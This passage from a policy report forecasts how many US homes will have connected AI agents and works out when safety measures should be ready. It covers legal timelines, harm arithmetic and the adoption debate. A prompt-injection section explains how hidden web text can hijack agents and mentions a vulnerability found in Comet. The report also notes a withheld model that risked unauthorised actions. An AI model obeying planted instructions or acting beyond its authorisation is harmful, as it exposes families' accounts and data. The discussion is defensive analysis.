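| OpenAI gives Dots to people who don't pay for ChatGPT | Add 0.1 to the rate | 20% |
| Courts let large retailers shut out agents, and most do | Subtract 0.1 from the rate | 12% |
| Banks or regulators cut off access after a serious failure | Lower the ceiling to 30% and subtract 0.2 from the rate | 8% |

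If a count for the end of 2026 showed that only 1 percent of homes had a connected agent, the median for 2030 would fall to 9 percent.

The share at the end of 2027 will be the most informative of the five observations because it tests the growth rate directly. If the true share were 3.5 percent, a survey of 2,000 households would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so it could distinguish 3.5 percent from 5 percent but not from 3 percent. The table deliberately uses a rate of 0.8, which is lower than the growth a jump in that year would show, because a slower year often follows a fast one, as happened with smart speakers.

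PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes retailers as split over how much access to give agents, with shoppers pressing for more. If Amazon and other large shops let agents in, a forecaster could add 0.1 to the rate instead of subtracting it. Sales figures would show whether that access makes a difference. State of AI's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* predicts that a major retailer will attribute more than 5 percent of its online sales to agent checkout, which had not happened at the time of writing.

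Forecasters shouldn't simply add these changes together, because that could count the same event twice. If OpenAI made Dots free in March 2027, the share of homes would probably be higher that December as a result. Once the December figure is available, forecasters should use it in place of the adjustment for Dots.

### How to score it

Scoring is easiest when the forecaster decides in advance who will measure the outcome and how. The best source would be a survey that recruits households at random and asks whether anyone in the home used an AI agent that could log in to an account or make a payment in the past seven days. The survey should name the main products. If no such survey exists, the forecaster could combine company figures for weekly users with connected accounts, after removing users in other countries and estimating how many users share a home. If neither source is available,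 the forecast goes unscored, and the forecaster shouldn't substitute whichever measure makes it look most accurate.

The State of AI Report, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is a useful model because it grades its own predictions. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), the report judged two of last year's ten predictions right, five partly right and three wrong. It grades a prediction with several conditions on all of them. By that rule, a survey showing that 16 percent of adults use an agent every week would not confirm the household forecast, because it would leave out account access and count people instead of homes. Lee points out that the report's newest list departs from its own good practice by predicting "AGI 2027" without defining AGI (artificial general intelligence).

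The median and the range need different tests. A sensible test for the median is whether it comes closer to the true figure than a simple benchmark, such as the 11 percent that a rate of 0.45 gives for 2030. Measured in log-odds, the median of 16 percent is closer if the true figure is above about 13 percent.

The interval score grades the range by adding its width to a penalty for missing the outcome, and a lower score is better. The width counts because otherwise a range from 0 to 100 percent would always get a perfect score. For an 80 percent range, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The range of 2 to 50 percent is 48 points wide, so it scores 48 whenever it contains the outcome. Suppose another forecaster had given a range of 10 to 25 percent. If the outcome were 20 percent, the narrower range would score 15 and beat the wider one. If the outcome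 were 30 percent, the narrower range would score 15 plus 50, or 65, and the wider one would do better.

The forecasts for 2027, 2028 and 2030 depend on each other. If agents spread unexpectedly fast in 2027, all three will probably be too low because of the same mistake. Judging whether a forecaster's 80 percent ranges contain the outcome four times in five takes dozens of forecasts on separate questions. It also takes a dated copy of every revision, because a forecast corrected in November 2030 would look much more accurate than the one people had to plan with in 2026.

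## Using the forecast to time safety work

The median forecast puts agents with access to an account or payment method in about 5 million US homes at the end of 2027 and 21 million at the end of 2030. Anyone planning safety work has to use those figures to estimate harm and set deadlines.

### Estimating the harm

A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

harmful errors a week = agents in use × actions per agent a week × share of actions that do harm

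An action here is anything that changes something outside the app, such as sending a message, placing an order or deleting a file. No company has published the last two numbers, so both are assumptions. Suppose each home has one agent that takes 20 actions a week.

| Share of actions that do harm | Harmful errors a week in 5 million homes | Harmful errors a week in 21 million homes |
|---|---|---|
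| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 42,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 4,200 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 420 |

If agents made one harmful error in every 100,000 actions, an average family would wait nearly a century for its first, but 21 million families would together have about 220,000 a year. A reviewer who tried an agent for a month would almost certainly see no harmful errors. A tester would need to see 300,000 actions without a harmful error to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000.

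The weekly total rises with adoption unless agents improve at least as quickly. Holding the total at 1,000 while the number of homes grows from 5 million to 21 million would require the rate to fall from one in 100,000 actions to one in 420,000. If families also gave their agents three times as much to do, the rate would have to fall to about one in 1.3 million.

### Fixes that take years

On the median forecast, the share of homes rises from 2 percent at the end of 2026 to 16 percent four years later, doubling every 16 months on average. On the fastest curve, which follows chatbot adoption from the point when chatbots had the same share, the first doubling takes less than seven months.

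| Wait for a protection, from the end of 2026 | Homes with a connected agent by then, central curve | Homes with a connected agent by then, fastest curve |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3% | 4% |
| 1 year | 4% | 7% |
| 3 years | 10% | 34% |
| 5 years | 23% | 48% |

Growth in adoption matters for protections that many organisations have to agree on, such as a testing standard or a law, and for weaknesses that nobody knows how to remove completely. It hardly matters for a bug that somebody knows how to fix, because a company can send the fix to every copy of a software agent within hours.

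### How long the law took after Mirai

In September 2016 a flood of traffic from hijacked home devices knocked security journalist Brian Krebs's website offline. A month later the same malicious software, Mirai, attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for hours. Mirai spread through cameras, video recorders and routers by trying about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords, and at its peak it controlled some 600,000 devices. Manufacturers could have given every device its own password, which was an obvious and cheap part of the remedy.

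| Protection | In force | Years after the attack on Dyn |
|---|---|---|
| California's connected device law | January 2020 | 3.2 |
| Britain's product security regime | April 2024 | 7.5 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | September 2026 | 9.9 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | December 2027 | 11.1 |

California requires "reasonable" security features, which for many devices means a unique password or one the owner must set before first use. Britain bans common default passwords and requires manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The EU act goes much further and covers software as well as hardware.

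NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that the Act's reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and the European Commission still lists December 11, 2027 for full application. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that products on the market before that date are generally exempt from the main duties unless their makers substantially modify them afterwards. If home cameras last seven years and sales are steady, more than half of those in use at the end of 2030 will predate the main duties.

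Linklaters' *EU Digital Omnibus* explains that the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. Those rules mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit, so the delay matters little for an agent that books swimming classes. Still, a safety plan that depends on a legal deadline should allow for a delay of a year or more.

Smart speakers give an idea of how widely a device can spread before security laws take effect, although Mirai did not target them. In Edison Research's surveys, ownership rose from 7 percent in early 2017, a few months after the Mirai attacks, to 27 percent in the year California's law took effect. It had levelled off by the time the British regime began.

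If a comparable attack on agents happened at the start of 2027 and lawmakers moved at California's pace, the first law would take effect in early 2030. By then 12 percent of homes would have a connected agent on the central curve, and nearly 40 percent on the fastest one.

A single case can't establish a normal delay, and there are reasons to expect a shorter one for agents. The attacks that used hijacked cameras hurt other people, so the cameras' owners rarely noticed and had little reason to complain or to pay more for a secure camera. Someone whose agent wastes $600 of their money will complain at once. Companies can also act before a law requires it, as some British firms did after the government published a voluntary code in 2018.

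### Laws that already reach household agents

The EU's new product liability directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove the maker was careless, and the maker can be liable for a defect that an update introduced after the sale.

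The directive covers only some of the harms an agent could do. It covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of personal data files, so a family could have a claim if an agent permanently deleted its photographs. But purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability under the directive by themselves, so it would probably not help a parent whose agent booked the wrong flights or gave a stranger the family's address. Those are two of the likelier ways for an agent to do harm, and the parent would have to rely on contract, consumer or data protection law.

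The Cyber Resilience Act would probably cover an agent that people install as an app, together with the servers it depends on. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, with a final report due within a month. If an agent simply misunderstands its user and orders the wrong car seat, its maker would not have to report the mistake, because it is not a security incident.

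The United States has no general safety law for consumer agents, but several existing laws apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as a company's false promise that its agent never buys anything without approval. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The state's connected device law covers physical products, so it applies to an Echo or a NEO robot but not to the Muse app.

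Payment law is harder to apply. Federal rules cap a customer's losses from unauthorised charges at $50 on a credit card and usually somewhat more on a debit card. But someone who lends a friend a debit card has generally authorised the friend's purchases, even if the friend overspends, and a court might treat an agent the same way. The customer would then have a stronger claim to a refund for a purchase that a criminal triggered through the agent than for one the agent got wrong. Nearly every state has adopted a 1999 model law under which software can form a contract without a person reviewing it, so an agent's orders would probably bind the family unless the shop accepted a return.

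### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text hidden in a web page, message or file that makes an agent follow an outsider's instructions. It works because a language model receives its user's request and the page it is reading as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell instructions from information. Krebs on Security (2026) describes agents as blurring the line between data and code. A parent would ignore a strange instruction on a swimming pool's website, but an agent might follow it as part of its errand.

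One attacker can reach many homes at once, so the earlier multiplication underestimates the danger. Suppose 1 percent of agents visit a popular shop on a given day, and hidden text there works on one in 200 of them. The attack would succeed in 250 homes if 5 million had agents, and in 1,050 if 21 million did. Attackers can also keep trying. If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 percent.

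*The 2025 AI Agent Index* documents prompt injection vulnerabilities in two of the five browser agents it covers. Security researchers found that text on a malicious page could act as a command in Perplexity's Comet, and that attackers could extract data from connected services. Perplexity has published research on defences, but the Index found no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

Developers train models to ignore planted instructions and add filters that look for them. Both help, but neither is reliable enough to protect a bank account on its own, so it is safer to limit what an agent can do if an attack succeeds. The programmer Simon Willison warns that it is dangerous for an agent to combine access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents data theft.

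OpenAI partly follows this approach with Dots. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that when a Dot does background research nobody asked for, it has read-only tools and can't send messages, change connected apps or control a browser. Purchases need approval, and users have to change their own passwords. But many useful errands need the whole combination. Booking the swimming class involves the family's calendar and login, a website that somebody else controls, and a form that sends information out. Protecting those errands requires narrow permissions and a check outside the model. A fixed $80 limit on payments, for example, holds even if hidden text has misled the model.

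### What should be ready before wide use

Safe defaults should be in place from the start because few people change their settings later. Muse's optional limits on permissions protect only those who choose them. A better default would cancel any permission that an agent has not used for 30 days. People who connect their email and then forget about the agent get no further benefit from the connection, but an attacker could still exploit it.

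The Index shows how much was missing, or at least undocumented, at the end of 2025. It covers 30 agents, 13 of them business platforms, and predates Muse and Dots.

| Protection | Agents with public documentation of it |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 of 30 |
| Built-in limits on permissions and actions | 8 of 30 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 of 30 |
| Safety testing by an outside party | 3 of 30 |

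The Index's researchers read public documents and did not test the agents, so a company may have had protections it never described. They wrote to all the companies but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A household or regulator is in much the same position, because it can't rely on a protection it can't confirm.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses protections outside the agent, including "rollbacks", which cancel or reverse what an agent has done. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments. An email service could likewise hold an agent's messages for ten minutes, and a storage service could keep deleted files for a month. If families noticed and reversed 60 percent of the 4,200 weekly errors in the earlier example, 1,680 would remain, the same number as if agents had made 60 percent fewer errors.

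Some harm can't be undone, such as an agent telling a stranger where a family lives. Easy reversals can also make developers and users careless, because somebody else bears the loss. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance with a deductible as one answer. Shops also object that demand is harder to predict if agents often cancel orders.

Rollbacks and tools for supervising an agent are useful even if only one company adopts them, but an identifier that lets websites recognise an agent is useful only if other parties accept it. Companies therefore need to start agreeing on one well before most homes have an agent. At the end of 2025, seven of the 30 agents in the Index published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them, while six imitated an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came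 from.

### What can develop during growth

Incident reporting becomes more informative as adoption grows. About 2.6 million homes probably have a connected agent today, and at the assumed error rate those agents would make about 520 harmful errors a week. If 1 percent of the people affected reported them, there would be about five reports a week, probably each on a different problem. With 21 million homes there would be about 42 reports a week, enough to show that several people had lost money on the same website.

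The company that runs an agent can miss much of the harm it causes, because the company sees what the agent sent but not what happened to the recipient. Chan and colleagues therefore propose letting other people, and even other agents, file reports. They also warn that capable agents could flood such a system with convincing false reports. Companies may stay silent to protect their reputations. Confidential reporting like that used in aviation could help, though it would make it harder to hold anyone responsible.

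Outside testing should begin before wide use and expand during growth, because testers need to know what families ask agents to do. It should cover the whole agent as well as the underlying model, since much of the risk comes from the tools, memory and permissions around the model. The Index found safety documents specific to the agent for only four of its 30 products. Nearly all the products relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so testers can concentrate on a few models, but a weakness in one of them could affect many brands.

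Liability law also develops through cases, so courts will need real disputes before they can decide whether a mistaken purchase was authorised, or when an agent's behaviour counts as a defect. Companies can help by keeping records of what the agent did, what text it had read and what its user approved. Without these records, neither the family nor the company could show whether a bad purchase came from a vague request, a faulty agent or an attack.

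### Acting too early or too late

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that applies to most of this work. People can easily change a technology early on, before they know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow". His example was the car, whose design would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the air pollution it would cause.

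Household agents fit only part of this description. Several of their harms are already known, and a company can change software far more easily than a city can rebuild its roads. But whatever other people build around the agent becomes hard to change. A payment standard will be expensive to replace once thousands of shops have adopted it, and so will commissions from sellers once a provider depends on them.

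Collingridge also proposed ways to live with his dilemma. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that he favoured decisions that are easy to correct, with low fixed costs and several alternatives still available. He also warned of a "hedging circle", in which planners expand supply because they expect demand to grow, and demand then grows because consumers adjust to the extra supply. An adoption forecast can contribute to such a circle if AI companies build enough computing capacity for a billion users and then need to find those users.

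The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asks a related question about when to work on dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. His main reason to wait is that people see a distant problem poorly and may spend years on the wrong part of it, which he calls nearsightedness. He thinks it plausible that specific research done too soon has less than a tenth of the value it would have later. Some work is better done early, such as correcting a wrong course, improving skills, recruiting more people, and work with what he calls serial depth, in which each stage has to finish before the next can begin.

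The same reasoning applies to a wrong purchase, though the harm is far smaller than an existential risk. A defence designed for Muse's current screens may be obsolete in a year, so there is little point in perfecting it now. Training testers and agreeing on how to count incidents will be useful whichever agent succeeds. Ord is least certain about serial depth, and the business examples he mentions last a couple of years at most. The Cyber Resilience Act took longer. The Commission proposed it in September 2022, it became law in late 2024, and the last standards on the Commission's timeline are due only six weeks before the main duties begin.

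### Turning the forecast into deadlines

To set a deadline for starting work on a protection, a planner chooses the adoption level by which it should exist and subtracts the time it takes to build from the date adoption is forecast to reach that level. If the level is 10 percent of homes, the median forecast reaches it around the end of 2029, but planning for that date would leave a 50 percent chance of being late.

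The right date depends on the costs of being early and late. If a year's delay costs *L* and finishing a year too soon costs *E*, the total expected cost is lowest when the chance that adoption has already passed the chosen level is:

E / (E + L)

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the acceptable chance of being late is 10 percent. The upper end of the forecast's 80 percent range reaches 10 percent of homes around March 2028, so that is the safer deadline. In the next table, the first three building times are assumptions, and the last is the time from the Cyber Resilience Act's proposal to its full application.

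| Work | Time needed | Latest start for the end of 2029 | Latest start for March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe defaults in one company's agent | 3 months | September 2029 | December 2027 |
| A way to undo actions across many shops | 18 months | June 2028 | September 2026 |
| A shared standard for outside testing | 2 years | December 2027 | March 2026 |
| A new law with technical standards | 5¼ years | September 2024 | December 2022 |

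Safe defaults should come much sooner than the table requires, because they take little to implement and also protect today's users. The shared undo system and the testing standard are already behind the safer schedule. A new law on the scale of the Cyber Resilience Act would be late even on the median forecast, so until about 2030 families will depend mostly on companies' own measures, shared standards and existing laws. A narrower law could be quicker. California's took effect about fifteen months after the governor signed it.

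### Does slow diffusion leave enough time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would question the urgency of such a schedule. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but gradually. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. Society therefore has many opportunities to intervene, even if the models improve very fast.

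They also argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because people who have access to a product don't necessarily use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose them on a given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. The narrow use of smart speakers also supports this argument.

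For safety, though, access can matter more than use. People have to learn what an agent is good for before they benefit from it, but an attacker needs only a working connection to their accounts. Most of the people who had set up Muse by October did not use it daily, but those who had connected an account, as some presumably had, were exposed even on days they did not use it. A forecast of weekly use can therefore underestimate exposure, which is another reason to let unused permissions expire.

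*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* at the AI Futures Project, replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most cautious. Hospitals were slow to install specialised prediction software, but doctors simply started using ChatGPT. The paper cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The figures differ at least partly because "clinical decisions" can include much more than diagnosis.

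The critics have a good point about software agents, which need no committee's approval and little new equipment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a stronger version of their argument, in which advanced systems adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that would normally delay their adoption. An agent that could teach its user what to delegate would shorten the learning period that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. But it could not make Amazon open its website to agents or make a reluctant family hand over a bank card. Robots face even more obstacles, and the critics accept that physical industry will be slower.

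Their most serious objection is that they think the adopters that matter most are AI laboratories, governments and the military, rather than households. They expect AI to enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years. A laboratory can use its newest model internally long before any family can, and if that model is dangerous, it makes no difference how many homes have an agent.

The timing of laboratory work needs a separate forecast. In September, for example, the day before OpenAI announced Dots, it held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers were worried about its behaviour. TechSpot reports that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised actions. The delay kept the model out of people's homes, but OpenAI's own staff had already been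 running it.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still considers the framework correct unless such a break occurs. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the break will happen and whether obstacles outside the laboratory would contain its effects. Household adoption curves can't settle either question, so work on the dangers of laboratory systems needs deadlines based on what the models can do and how the laboratories use them.

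Planners can start safety work on household agents before knowing whether adoption will be fast or slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that policies designed for rapid deployment may be premature, while those that assume slow adoption may be insufficient. Expiring permissions, reversible purchases and a simple way to report harm would waste little if agents stayed in 2 percent of homes. A mistake about licensing every shopping agent would be much more serious, so it makes sense to wait for the 2027 adoption figures before deciding.
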